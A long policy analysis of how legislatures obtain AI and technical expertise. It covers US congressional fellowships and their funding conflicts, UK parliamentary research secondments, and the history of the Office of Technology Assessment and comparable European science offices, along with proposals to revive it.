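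Lawmakers heard a good deal about catastrophic risk in 2023. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Jeff Alstott of RAND, a think tank, and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Alstott was not one of the fellows. Politico counted $15.5 million in Open Philanthropy grants to RAND that year and $97 million to a Georgetown University think tank since 2019, compared with about $3 million for the first Horizon cohort. If this money shifted Congress' attention, the fellows may have been a small part of the reason.

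The critics also did not show that attention to long-term risks reduced attention to bias or privacy. RAND's spokesperson argued that analysts can discuss both kinds of risk, and Horizon fellows have worked on subjects such as auditing AI tools for fairness. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, so the long-term risks look less remote, but lawmakers may still have neglected bias or privacy in the meantime. Someone could find out by sorting each host office's AI bills and hearing questions by subject, before and after a fellow arrived, and comparing them with those of similar offices.

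### Do offices come to depend on free labour?

The programmes largely accept this criticism. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices should ideally have permanent experts and that he hoped fellowships would become unnecessary. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office hosted one of the AAAS fellows, called such programmes essential because congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed".

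Relying on fellows is a problem even if they are all impartial. Kevin Kosar pointed out to Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress doesn't build up lasting expertise. Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress' fellows would like to stay in Congress, but just under a third of all its fellows can.

Dependence on fellows also undermines the legal basis of the fellowships. The rules allow them because they mainly educate the fellow, which is hard to believe if an office can't handle AI without one. Yet the ethics committees largely let the member who gets the free help judge whether a fellowship meets this standard. TechCongress' rule against consecutive placements in one office is a sensible precaution.

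Whether fellowships cause Congress to underspend on staff is much less clear. POGO cites a Brookings Institution count in which House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, before Horizon existed or TechCongress had placed anyone. Some fellowships also lead to public jobs, as when the Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow. Free experts may still make it easier for members to put off paying for their own, but nobody has tested this by comparing hiring in offices with and without fellows.

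### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it would leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published placements | Hidden funders | The conflict itself | A few hours of paperwork per fellow |
| Recusal | Work on a bill that affects a funder | Funders' influence on who applies | The fellow's help where it may be most useful |
| Pooled funding | Control by one donor | Interests that the donors share | Donors with a cause may give less |
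| Limits on later employment | Favours for a future employer, and lobbying of the old office | Influence during the fellowship | Fewer applicants from AI research |
| Public funding | Private funders' influence and dependence on them | Fellows' own views and career hopes | About $6 million a year for 40 people |

Publishing placements is the obvious first step, because it is easy and recusal can't work without it. POGO, which sponsors congressional fellows itself, posts a form for each one that gives the stipend and the supervising office. An AI programme should add the subjects the fellow works on and every large donor, including those who give through another fund. Colleagues could then judge how much to discount the fellow's advice.

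POGO also talks with its fellows only about employment matters such as pay. This protects the host office, but if a research institute did the same with its own staff, they couldn't bring questions from Congress back to its researchers. A better rule would let fellows pass on technical questions with the office's permission, as long as they publish the questions for all researchers and don't show them to their sponsor first.

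Recusal works best when the funder's interest is narrow. A fellow whose pay comes from a chipmaker can leave chip exports to a colleague and still help with privacy. But if AI companies pay for an AI specialist, strict recusal would rule out most of the work the office wanted the specialist to do. Refusing the companies' money would be simpler. TechCongress no longer accepts corporate funding, although a LinkedIn co-founder funded its launch.

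Pooling donations reduces any one donor's power only if the donors want different things. Five AI companies would still share an interest in how Congress regulates AI, so a pool needs a cap on each industry's share. Blind funding, in which neither the fellow nor the office knows who paid, would remove any temptation to please the donors, but it would conflict with the Senate's requirement that offices identify every source. Horizon refuses donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. This helps, but it doesn't address donors who ask for nothing and still expect to like the results.

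Limits on later employment address a motive that the press articles mostly left out. A fellow who hopes to join an AI company has a reason to please it, whoever pays the stipend. Senate staff already have to step back from matters involving a prospective employer, but under the 2026 training, only once they are considering an actual offer. After they leave, most junior staff who go to work for an organisation with lobbyists can't lobby their old office for a year, though they can still give advice behind the scenes. Extending the ban to all work at AI companies would deter many technical researchers and stop others from taking what they learned back to the laboratory. A one-year ban on lobbying the host office, with recusal starting at the first serious job conversation, would have much smaller drawbacks.

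Only public funding would directly address Congress's dependence on outside funders. Hiring 40 technologists would cost Congress about $5.9 million a year at $147,000 each, Horizon's middle rate for 2027 including benefits. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment would cost closer to $100 million, according to Transformer. But party leaders might steer publicly funded posts towards allies, and a later Congress could abolish them as easily as an earlier one closed that office.

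## Evaluations of researchers seconded to parliaments

Public money already pays for AI expertise in the UK Parliament. Since 2023, Parliament has brought in mid-career researchers, called Thematic Research Leads, on secondment for three days a week while they keep their university posts. In theory, this arrangement is well suited to carrying knowledge from Parliament back to researchers. Researchers who have held similar placements say they returned with a better idea of what policymakers want. There is much less evidence that they then changed what they studied, and former fellows wrote or co-wrote most of the evaluations of these placements.

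### The terms of the job

According to UK Parliament's *2027–2029 Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads* (2026), the guidance for applicants to the next round, UKRI covers 80% of the cost of each post and the lead's university covers the rest. For most posts the total should not exceed £240,000 over two years, so a university may have to pay £48,000. Parliament contributes supervision, training, a desk and a computer. At that ceiling, seven leads would cost about £840,000 a year.

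Each lead works in a host office under a parliamentary supervisor. Leads help produce evidence for both Houses, help researchers and Parliament exchange knowledge, and share what they learn with other leads. Leads sometimes have only a couple of days to answer a request, and a committee may switch inquiries while a lead is still preparing a briefing.

Leads work for Parliament three days a week but can do some of that work elsewhere. The guidance tells applicants to budget for travel to Westminster on three of their roughly 13 working days a month. This opens the job to people who live far from London, but a lead who is seldom there will probably hear fewer of the questions staff ask whoever is nearby.

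Applicants must declare any personal, professional or financial interest that could make them partial or appear so, and some conflicts disqualify them. Leads and their universities must also report conflicts that arise later, and the House of Commons makes the final decision on how to handle them. The agreement doesn't provide for publishing these declarations, whereas the US Senate's forms on who pays its fellows are public. Leads also can't publicly give personal views on politically controversial issues, so an AI researcher who has campaigned for or against regulation would have to stop for two years.

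Other conditions exclude many AI specialists. Professors and company employees can't apply. People who have lived outside the UK for more than two of the past five years can't get the necessary security clearance, which is an obstacle in such an international field.

The terms also make it harder for leads to tell colleagues at their home institutions what lawmakers need. Leads must keep confidential information secret indefinitely, including a committee's private discussions. Before giving a public talk or submitting an article based on what they learned in the role, they must give the host office eight weeks' notice and make any changes it requests. If the work relies on confidential material, the notice period is ten weeks and the office can ask for a delay of up to six months.

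Suppose a committee realises in private that no existing test could verify a company's claims about its AI model. Under the agreement, the AI lead would need a supervisor's written authorisation to tell university colleagues that someone should build one. Parliament could give that authorisation within a day, but it is unclear whether supervisors regularly authorise such disclosures.

### From three leads to eight

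Research Live's *Parliamentary research leads pilot expanded for autumn 2024* reports that the pilot ran from January 2023 to summer 2024 with three leads. They covered climate, international affairs, and Parliament and the constitution. Eight leads started in September 2024, and Loughborough University lists six of their themes as new, including AI and digital. UK Parliament now names only seven people for that round, and the climate lead is not among them.

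The call for 2027–29 offers seven posts, one of them for AI, digital and technology. Applications closed in August 2026 and the new leads start in April 2027. The current AI lead's grant ran to September 2026, so unless Parliament extended the post, there will be no AI lead for about six months, even though the channel is supposed to be permanent.

UK Parliament justified the expansion by saying that evidence suggested the pilot was having a positive impact, but it doesn't seem to have published an evaluation. The public evidence comes mainly from the leads and the officials who run the scheme. In UK Parliament's *Tamsin Edwards*, the pilot's climate lead describes co-writing library briefings on climate policy, training staff to use international climate assessments, and organising a discussion for about 60 people. Edwards specialises in ice sheets and glaciers but worked mainly on other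 topics. She compares the role to that of a chief scientific adviser in a government department.

The effect on careers is easier to see. *Embedded inside Parliament, influence of academics grows* (Times Higher Education, 2024) reports that all three pilot leads became professors during the scheme, although the posts are open only to people below that rank. Four of the seven people on Parliament's list for 2024–26 are also professors now. Parliament may be choosing people who were about to be promoted anyway. Still, seven of the ten have become professors, which should reassure researchers who worry that policy work will hold them back.

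### What the AI lead did

Varuna De Silva, the AI lead for 2024–26, studies how groups of AI agents learn together and how machines can combine several kinds of data, such as video and radar. His team has applied this work to drones, warehouse trucks and football. Loughborough University's *Professor Varuna De Silva* lists what he did for Parliament:

- advice to the Commons science committee on low-energy computing, for an inquiry into future computing power
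- advice to the same committee on technology to reduce phone theft, which involved talking to Apple, Samsung and Google
- a private briefing for the Joint Committee on Human Rights on the most advanced AI systems
- a private briefing for a House of Lords committee on AI and copyright
- a written brief for the Treasury Committee on AI in financial services
- training for parliamentary staff on AI in criminal justice

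That is a useful amount of work for a part-time post, and most of it was for select committees, the groups of MPs or peers who scrutinise government. But hardly anyone could specialise in all of these subjects, so a lead needs to know whom to call. De Silva told Times Higher Education that the leads are merely "channels" through which other academics can reach Parliament. There seems to be no public count of the academics he brought in or the recommendations his advice changed. Much of that advice was private, so outsiders may never be able to trace its effects.

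His own research also shows no clear change. Since taking the post, he has won two other grants, one for neural networks that handle wireless communication and sensing, and one for simulating swarms of drones, which builds on a project he began in 2023. Neither obviously came from a question Parliament asked. The closest link between his research and his work for Parliament is neuromorphic computing, which uses designs inspired by the brain. De Silva advised the science committee on it, and three of his doctoral students work on related topics. But the committee may well have asked him because he already knew the subject.

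De Silva also co-founded a sports analytics company, runs a data science consultancy and sits on another firm's advisory board. Such outside ties are common among applied AI researchers, and he may have declared all of them to Parliament. Publishing the declarations would let people outside Parliament judge whether the ties matter to a particular inquiry.

The University of Exeter's *How Thematic Research Leads Work with Parliament* (2026) covers an event where the 2024–26 leads described their experience. They said the scheme had helped them understand potential research priorities, and they wanted to find ways to turn policy into research as well as research into policy. This is encouraging, but it suggests that turning policy into research was still mostly an ambition after nearly two years.

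### Parliament's questions in writing

Parliament can also tell researchers what it needs by publishing Areas of Research Interest (ARIs), which are lists of subjects on which a public body wants evidence. ARIs grew out of a 2015 review of the UK's research councils, and government departments now have to publish them (Smithson, Mycock and Buckley, 2026, *A review of 'Areas of Research Interest' (ARIs)*). A committee of senior MPs later recommended that select committees publish them too, because too few academics were giving evidence and those who did came from too narrow a range.

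Rob Davies of University College London led work on the first two lists during a fellowship in the House of Commons. In *Beyond the usual suspects*, he describes developing them with the committees on international development and international trade. The trade committee's list for 2021 had five areas. Staff can use responses to the lists to plan future work, so researchers can contribute before a committee has settled on its questions. Committees still issue a call for evidence for each inquiry.

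About 40% of the people who responded to the first list had never dealt with Parliament before, and the early figure for the second was just under 50%. These are good results for a scheme meant to reach new people, but Davies doesn't give the number of respondents, so the number of new people may have been small. Responding is also much easier than starting a new study, and Davies reports no new research that began with either list.

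Smithson and colleagues reviewed the evidence on such lists across government, parliaments and other public bodies. They think the lists have widened participation and made it easier for public bodies to explain what they need. But researchers who respond get little or no feedback and rarely find out whether their contribution had any effect. The lists have also had little of the hoped-for influence on research funding.

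These criticisms deserve extra weight because Buckley helps lead a national programme that promotes the lists. They also help explain where the return direction fails. Lawmakers can use a list to tell researchers what research they need, but researchers still need a reason to spend a year on it. An entry on how to verify a company's safety tests might interest many AI researchers, but most would still work on whatever their grants pay for.

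### Shorter fellowships in Parliament

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) also hosts doctoral students for about three months. Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *New opportunities for the research community to engage with Parliament* (2026) advertises a 13-week placement in which most fellows help write short briefings on emerging science. Fellows don't have to be technical specialists. According to Durham University's *Durham researcher informs UK energy security and AI policy* (2025), an anthropology student co-wrote a POST briefing on AI and energy security.

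*Understanding the outcomes and impacts from PhD policy fellowship schemes* (Parry, 2021) reviewed these placements for POST. Some fellows went on to influential policy jobs, and some joined the staff of Parliament. Those who stayed in universities often found that the fellowship gave them focus when they applied for grants or published papers. This is some of the better evidence that working in a parliament influences researchers' later work, because it concerns the research itself and not just attitudes to policy. Examples of grants shaped by a parliamentary question would strengthen it. Parry was a parliamentary fellow while writing the review and later became a Thematic Research Lead.

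More senior academics have come to Parliament on part-time fellowships, many of which their universities paid for. In 2016 parliamentary offices advertised six specific projects and received 22 applications. An open call the next year, in which academics proposed their own projects, drew 49 applications, but the advertised projects gave researchers a clearer idea of what Parliament needed.

*Academic Fellows in Parliaments* (Arnott, Bennister and colleagues, 2019), written by four fellows, reports on a workshop where fellows and parliamentary staff discussed how these schemes were going. Many of the problems came from confusion about roles. Some fellows felt isolated and didn't know what they were supposed to do, while staff were unsure whether they were mentors, supervisors or managers. Staff also wondered how much they could ask of people whom Parliament wasn't paying.

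Committees were especially difficult places to work because they needed answers quickly and changed their plans, while fellows tended to over-prepare and include too many references. Some participants thought fellows would fit in better at the parliamentary libraries. Placing AI researchers involves the same trade-off, since a library is a calmer place to write a careful briefing but a committee team is closer to decisions.

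A less obvious problem was a lack of feedback. One fellow's work helped committee members assess evidence and make decisions, but fellows in such cases may not know which parts of their work had the most effect, and it may not be possible to share those details with their universities. Without that information, researchers can't do much to make their next study more useful. Even a short private conversation at the end of an inquiry would help, if the committee allowed it.

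### Twenty-four fellows in government

The most detailed evaluation, *Stepping Out* (Flinders and Benson-Egglenton, 2024), covers the first group of 24 fellows in a scheme that placed researchers in government. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), part of UKRI, began sending researchers to UK departments and devolved governments in 2021. The 24 fellows came from 20 universities and worked for ten hosts.

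A fellowship lasted up to 18 months. Fellows could spend up to three months preparing part-time, 6 to 12 months with the host, and then up to three months sharing what they had learned. The American congressional fellowships could sensibly copy the last stage, because it gives researchers paid time to tell others what policymakers need.

Two early surveys got very few replies, so the evaluators relied on interviews with 18 fellows and 11 host staff in early 2024. They concluded that the scheme had been very successful and had exceeded its ambitions. All 18 fellows interviewed had enjoyed it, and none of the 24 fellows in the scheme had dropped out. Hosts valued having someone who could challenge their assumptions, and several ran drop-in sessions where officials could ask a fellow for advice. One fellow reported helping to distribute £400 million of public money for cleaner transport.

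Some fellows also expected their research to change. One had learned to frame research to be both academically sound and useful to policymakers. Another said that exposure to real policy problems revealed topics that academics might otherwise miss. Many fellows kept working with their hosts afterwards, which makes lasting effects more likely. But the evaluators didn't count how many new projects began with a host's question.

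The complaints are more specific than the praise. Some hosts wanted a report on one subject, while their fellows thought the job was to build connections. One fellow pleased most colleagues but disappointed a manager by not producing a report. Another had three managers within a few months. Fellows who kept some university duties found that the two part-time jobs added up to more than full-time work, and one put the total at 120% or 125% of full-time.

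Publication was a particular problem because universities reward papers, but hosts worried about confidential data and political embarrassment. One fellow returned with no publications after 18 months, and the university's promotion process treated that time as a pause in the fellow's career. Others lost access to government computer systems as soon as their placements ended, before they had finished their work.

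The terms for the 2027 research leads address some of these complaints:

| Complaint about earlier schemes | What the 2027–29 terms do about it |
|---|---|
| Unclear role | The lead and the House of Commons discuss and update objectives throughout |
| Managers who leave | Parliament may appoint a second supervisor but doesn't have to |
| Two jobs at once | The post is still part-time, and the university must confirm its support |
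| Trouble publishing | Leads can publish, but the host office must approve the final version |
| Slow contracts | Everyone signs a standard agreement, which lawyers from more than ten universities helped to develop |
| Sudden loss of access | Leads return passes and equipment at the end; an extension needs the consent of all three parties |

The ESRC evaluation probably makes the scheme look somewhat better than it was. Ten people the evaluators had hoped to interview were on long-term leave or had left their jobs. Staff turnover was one of the main complaints, so some of them might have described the placements that went worst. UKRI, which funds the fellowships, commissioned the evaluation. Flinders had once been a parliamentary fellow, and former fellows know which questions to ask but also have reason to think well of fellowships.

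A comparison group would help more than further interviews. The scheme received 96 applications for its first round, dozens of them unsuccessful. An evaluator could compare the grants and papers of fellows and unsuccessful applicants for a few years before and after 2021, to see whether the fellows moved further towards questions that government had asked. The comparison would be imperfect because the hosts chose the people they thought best, but it would go beyond what fellows say about themselves.

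The findings apply only in part to parliaments. Parliamentary fellows also faced confusion about their roles and competing deadlines, so these problems are likely in an AI secondment too. The benefits may be harder to reproduce, because a select committee mostly has to persuade others to act, whereas a department holds data, runs programmes and can commission research.

### A few days in government, and company staff

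The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, runs a pairing scheme that takes much less time than a secondment. In March 2025 it brought 30 scientists to Westminster for four days. Collomosse (2025), in *Trading places in parliament*, describes shadowing an official who worked on AI and disinformation in the UK's science and technology department. The European Parliament's similar scheme is more relevant to a legislature because it pairs scientists with members of parliament.

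In a few days, a researcher can make a contact and see how quickly officials work, but can't help with a bill or learn which technical questions keep coming up. In Loughborough University's *Bridging Minds*, another participant, whose placement dealt with AI adoption, resolves to follow government consultations more closely and keep in touch with civil servants. The organisers could easily find out how many participants act on such intentions by asking them a year later. Pairing is probably most useful as a first step for researchers who are considering a longer secondment.

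Transformer reports that the UK government also borrows staff from industry. This can bring in people who have worked on the newest AI systems, whom universities often can't supply. But an employee who expects to return to their company has a conflict of interest that a university researcher usually doesn't, because the company will decide on their next promotion and may have money at stake in the rules that the host is writing.

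The information a researcher brings back from parliament becomes a problem when the employer is an AI company. If a university researcher returns knowing which safety test the government lacks, other researchers may start to build one. A company whose employee returns with the same knowledge may learn what a future rule will require before its competitors do. Parliament's agreement with its research leads forbids universities to make them disclose confidential information. A similar promise from an AI company would be hard to enforce, because an employee who knows what regulators plan to test can steer the company's work without telling anyone why.

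Keeping company staff from working on rules that affect their employer would reduce the risk but waste some of their expertise. They could still teach officials how AI systems work and where tests tend to fail. If the host published the technical questions that came up, the employer's competitors and university researchers would see them at the same time as the employer.

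## Case histories of legislatures' own science offices

An in-house science office can keep its staff, its contacts and its record of lawmakers' requests for as long as the legislature funds it. A seconded researcher leaves after a year or two, and the next one has to learn the job from scratch. The US Congress funded its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from 1974 to 1995. Several European parliaments set up similar offices, some of which have lasted more than 30 years.

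### From a chair's request to a published report

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment largely because it depended on the executive branch for technical advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's 1963 complaint that committees relied on testimony from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money. A committee that learns about AI mainly from AI companies has much the same problem.

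According to a flow chart from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a study usually began with informal talks between OTA staff and a committee. The committee's chair then made a formal request, sometimes on behalf of the senior member of the other party. OTA staff checked whether they had the resources and whether both parties were interested. The director then took a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether to go ahead. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party.

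Next, the staff assembled an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* explains that a panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. The staff did not try to make the members agree, and remained responsible for the text. Meanwhile, contractors analysed data or wrote case studies, and workshops brought in more specialists. After reviews by staff and outside experts, the draft went to the director and then to the board, which authorised its release. The committee got the full report, every member of Congress got a summary, and the public could read both.

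This process is close to the one Krishna and Morgan's model supports, because people with opposed interests could criticise the same draft before OTA's staff decided which objections were right.

Early on, contractors did most of the work for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but their reports were too technical for congressional staff to use. Peter Blair, a former OTA assistant director, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that OTA's own staff then began to write the reports, using the contractors' work as raw material. He also says that after its first assessment, OTA stopped recommending policies and instead set out the likely consequences of each option.

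The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced 755 reports, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). That total includes background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings, so there were far fewer full assessments. OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in its last full year, when it had around 200 staff. It started roughly 20 projects a year, which works out at about $1.1 million each.

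OTA did some of its most useful work after publishing its assessments. When Congress was debating clean air legislation in the late 1980s, Blair says, both sides of a committee could ask the staff who had worked on an assessment to model how a clause would affect a particular state. An AI office could do the same for a disputed definition in a bill, and answer in days because the slow research would already be finished.

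### Why Congress closed it

In the 1994 elections, Republicans won control of the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut government. That December, Senate Republicans voted to recommend abolishing OTA.

Amo Houghton, a Republican who led OTA's board, tried to save its work by proposing to move it to the Library of Congress with about a quarter less money. The House agreed by a wide margin. The amendment technically needed a second vote, and this time party leaders told Republicans to oppose it. The presiding member ended the vote with the amendment one vote short, while two supporters were running down the aisle. After an uproar, the House voted again the next day and passed it comfortably. The Congressional Research Service states that this amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a Senate committee report saying that the House adopted it. The Senate narrowly rejected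 a similar proposal, and the final bill funded only OTA's closure.

Slowness was the best founded of critics' three main charges against OTA. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020) reports that assessments took 18 months on average. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, later said that too many arrived after Congress had decided. George Brown, a Democrat on the board, replied that a careful study of a complex question takes time. OTA also gave briefings and, in its busiest periods, testified more than once a week. These are fair replies for subjects like nuclear waste, but an AI study that took 18 months would describe models that companies had already replaced.

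Ron Packard, who wrote the House bill that cut OTA's funding, argued that it duplicated work other agencies did or could do. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, answered that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% at what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Later events mostly support Grassley, since GAO published no technology assessment until 2002 and had published only 16 by April 2020.

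The charge of partisanship came mainly from OTA's work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A 1984 OTA background paper cast doubt on whether it would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of OTA of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Three outside reviewers advised OTA's director not to withdraw the paper, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1995, however, the Republican Curt Weldon told the House that OTA's studies had supplied much of the argument for an $800 million increase in missile defence spending. OTA's work helped both sides of the dispute, so the office probably wasn't simply partisan, but some Republicans still saw it that way.

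None of these charges seems to have been the main reason for the closure. Graves and Schuman think Republican leaders mostly wanted a symbolic cut. A Heritage witness told Congress that OTA did "good work and useful work" but that abolishing it would give Republicans the moral authority to cut other agencies. OTA was an easy choice because it took less than 1% of the legislative branch's budget, so leaders could claim to have closed a whole agency while giving up little themselves. Some Democrats agreed, including Senator Harry Reid, who called it a luxury.

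OTA's board was split evenly between the parties, and its Republican members fought for the office until the end. That is more cross-party support than most AI channels are likely to get, and it still wasn't enough to save OTA. Guston's theory of boundary organisations needs refining to account for which politicians are satisfied. The board had 12 of Congress's 535 voting members, and only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study. Blair says that OTA had few supporters among ordinary members, and that the many newcomers of 1995 didn't know what it was.

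An office that answered small questions from any member would have had more defenders, but it might still have closed, because Congress was cutting nearly everything that supported its own work. Between 1994 and 1996, House committees lost a third of their staff and GAO lost a fifth.

### The offices that survive

The surviving offices differ most in how quickly they answer and in how much of the work they give to outsiders.

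| Office | Who sets the agenda | How long an answer takes | How outside AI researchers take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (closed 1995) | Committee chairs, with the board's approval | One to two years; briefings sooner | Would have served as panellists, contractors, reviewers and temporary staff |
| GAO science team | Committees, through requests and laws; GAO itself for some work | Often a year or more; short explainers sooner | Expert meetings, interviews and reviews |
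| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | About three months for a short briefing | Interviews, reviews and fellowships |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag | A committee of the Bundestag | Up to two years; under six months for its ChatGPT study | Commissioned reports and reviews |
| European Parliament's science and technology panel | Members of the European Parliament | Several months to over a year | Contracts to write studies, workshops and a pairing scheme |

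GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. Duffany (2025) reports in *Bring back the OTA* that the team had published close to 40 technology assessments by September 2025, or about six a year. The team also writes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents, and advises congressional staff directly. For its first technology assessment, in 2002, GAO drew on 35 outside experts at two meetings that the National Academies helped convene.

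The team's critics mostly object to its place inside an auditing agency. Blair thinks the team hasn't matched OTA in peer review or in access to expert staff and advisers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, values the team's AI reports but says Congress still needs continuous access to a wide range of experts.

Being part of a larger agency makes the team less likely to be abolished as a symbolic gesture, but it doesn't protect the team's budget. In 2025 a House budget bill, the same kind of bill that closed OTA, proposed cutting GAO's funding by about half. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that the agency would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and cut back its investment in science and technology, but the team survived.

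The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with donations, and Parliament later took over the cost. The office usually produces briefings of a few pages. An adviser or a doctoral fellow interviews people from universities, companies, government and charities, and specialists then check the draft. A briefing takes three months, which is quick enough to inform many inquiries but too slow for a vote the following week. The format leaves little room for new analysis, so the office mostly tells members what researchers already know and where they disagree. Parliament can get more tailored advice from its seconded Thematic Research Leads.

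A research institute that is now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run the German Bundestag's science office under fixed-term contracts since 1990. The Bundestag's research committee chooses the topics, and members from each party group follow the work. The office's staff work among active researchers, which ought to help the legislature's questions reach scientists. When each contract ends, the Bundestag can change the terms without closing the office.

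The office published a study of ChatGPT and similar models within six months of ChatGPT's launch, one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI anywhere, according to Transformer. It worked this quickly by writing a background paper instead of a full assessment, but OpenAI still released GPT-4, a much stronger model, before the study came out. The case is a good argument for having an office ready when a technology arrives, because a parliament that had to hire people first would have taken far longer. The study's speed doesn't show whether it changed any German law.

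The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology consists of members from several committees. They choose the subjects, and the Parliament's research service often pays universities or consultancies to write the studies. An AI researcher can therefore write a whole study for lawmakers without leaving a university. But the author's contract ends with the study, so nobody may be available to answer if a member asks a year later whether the conclusions still hold.

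For AI, the British timetable combined with German preparation for sudden developments looks more useful than OTA's standard assessment, judged on speed. No study seems to have compared these offices' effects on legislation, and the legislatures they serve differ too much for a simple comparison to settle which approach works better.

### The case for rebuilding

The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office just by funding it. Congress did this with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that studies government procedures, which it defunded in 1995 and revived in 2009 with $1.5 million.

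In 2019 the House approved $6 million for OTA, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount. OTA's old budget, about $45 million in today's money, paid for around 200 people. At the same cost per person, $6 million would pay for roughly 27, which might be enough for a useful AI group but not for an office that covers all of science. Zach Graves estimates that a modern equivalent would cost nearly $100 million, more than 16 times the amount requested, so people who say they want OTA back may have very different offices in mind.

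The latest argument for revival is about AI. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues that lawmakers once had a good source of information on new technologies outside the industry, and that Congress should rebuild it. Transformer listed other options in June 2026, including more money for GAO's science team and a new congressional office of specialists in regulation.

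Other proposals would change how a new office works. An article in *Governing* suggests replacing the separate panel OTA formed for each study with standing committees of outside experts, including one on software and AI. Members might serve for five years. This would save the months it took to form a panel, and members would learn what Congress tends to ask. But five years is a long time in AI, so the software and AI committee would need some seats with shorter terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* also supports expert councils and proposes that they help staff who need quick answers.

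Graves and Schuman would leave most technology assessment with GAO and create a smaller office to look ahead. That long-term work is harder to protect. Blair recalls that when OTA's second director drew up a list of long-term priorities, the committee chairs on the board resisted because it competed with their own requests. An AI office would have the same trouble if each committee wanted help with this month's bill while the office needed to work now on a test that next year's bill would depend on. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for long-term questions would help, as long as the board couldn't divert it.

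People interviewed for a 2019 study that Congress ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration wanted a "standing roster of experts", according to the American Institute of Physics. A roster would cost very little and wouldn't need a new agency, but someone would have to keep it current and record each expert's employer and funders.

The main obstacle to a new OTA is political. A House bill to modernise it had 50 Democratic cosponsors and one Republican in 2019. Later versions had 31 and then 11, all Democrats. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who had sponsored the Senate version, didn't plan to do so again. Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back* suggests that a new Democratic majority could fund the office and hire some of the experts who have left federal agencies. That could open the office quickly, but if one party founds it and staffs it with people who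 left government under the other, it would start with less bipartisan support than OTA had when it closed.

### Could it hire AI researchers?

Kevin Kosar, who supports rebuilding Congress's science office, concedes that such offices won't get people "at the cutting edge of AI". Congress can't match the salaries and stock that AI companies offer, and a researcher who leaves frontier research for several years may find it hard to return. He is right about permanent staff, and a rebuilt office should plan for that.

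OTA kept a permanent core staff and recruited its many temporary staff for particular studies. Blair adds that when its subjects changed, OTA could replace staff much more easily than the other support agencies could. An AI office could offer posts of 6 to 18 months to people who test models, with rules that bar them from working on questions that affect a past or future employer.

The permanent staff would need a different skill, the ability to judge other people's advice. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House who oversaw OTA's closure, argued that members could get scientific advice "directly from scientists and not from staff". The current argument for direct contact between lawmakers and AI researchers is similar. Blair replies that Congress already has plenty of scientists to talk to and needs something like a house inspector, who can assess the quality of what they and others say.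 Blair had also seen a scientific society try to connect its local chapters with their representatives. This worked in some places, but training scientists to be useful to a congressional office took enormous effort.

Blair worked at OTA for years and wrote a book in its favour, so Blair's preference for an office is unsurprising. The point still seems right, because someone can tell that a safety test had too few participants without being able to train a frontier model.

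The harder problem is getting access to what the companies know. An office has an advantage here over a fellow or a volunteer panel. OTA's board could subpoena documents if a majority agreed. It never used this power, because the committee chairs on the board could get reluctant agencies to cooperate in other ways. A revived board could in principle subpoena an AI company's unpublished test results, although the companies would probably fight it. OTA's statute also forbids it to operate laboratories or test facilities, which might stop it from testing models itself. Before reviving the office, Congress should clarify whether it could run such tests, or plan to pay outside laboratories to do them.

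### Carrying questions back to researchers

The 1972 law required OTA to identify where its assessments needed more research and to stay in contact with the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. Most channels have less than these provisions, but the contact was mainly about research on technology assessment itself. OTA had no general budget for paying scientists to fill the gaps it found.

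The best example of a legislature's science office influencing research comes from medicine. In a 1995 tribute that the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted, Houghton credits the office with showing, in the late 1970s, that decisions about medical technology rested on little good information, and with preparing the way for the field that now evaluates such technology. If that's right, questions from Congress helped to create a line of research. But Houghton was praising an office he had just failed to save, and rising medical costs gave researchers and insurers their own reasons to develop the field.

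OTA also exposed many outsiders to lawmakers' questions. Houghton mentions as many as 1,500 advisers in some years, and OTA itself put the number of panellists and workshop participants at nearly 5,000 a year, but these figures may cover different groups. Houghton reports that advisers felt better prepared for decisions in their own fields. This is encouraging, as is the similar finding from the matching trial in Congress, but nobody seems to have checked what OTA's advisers studied afterwards.

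A permanent office should do well at three of the five steps a question has to pass through. Its staff can turn a vague request into a question that research can answer, its panels bring the question to the right people, and the office will still exist when the answer arrives. If the chance of success at each of those three steps rose from 70% to 90% and the other two stayed at 70%, the chance of completing all five would rise from about 17% to about 36%. The remaining weak points are giving a researcher a reason to take up the question and getting the work done in time, and money would help with both.

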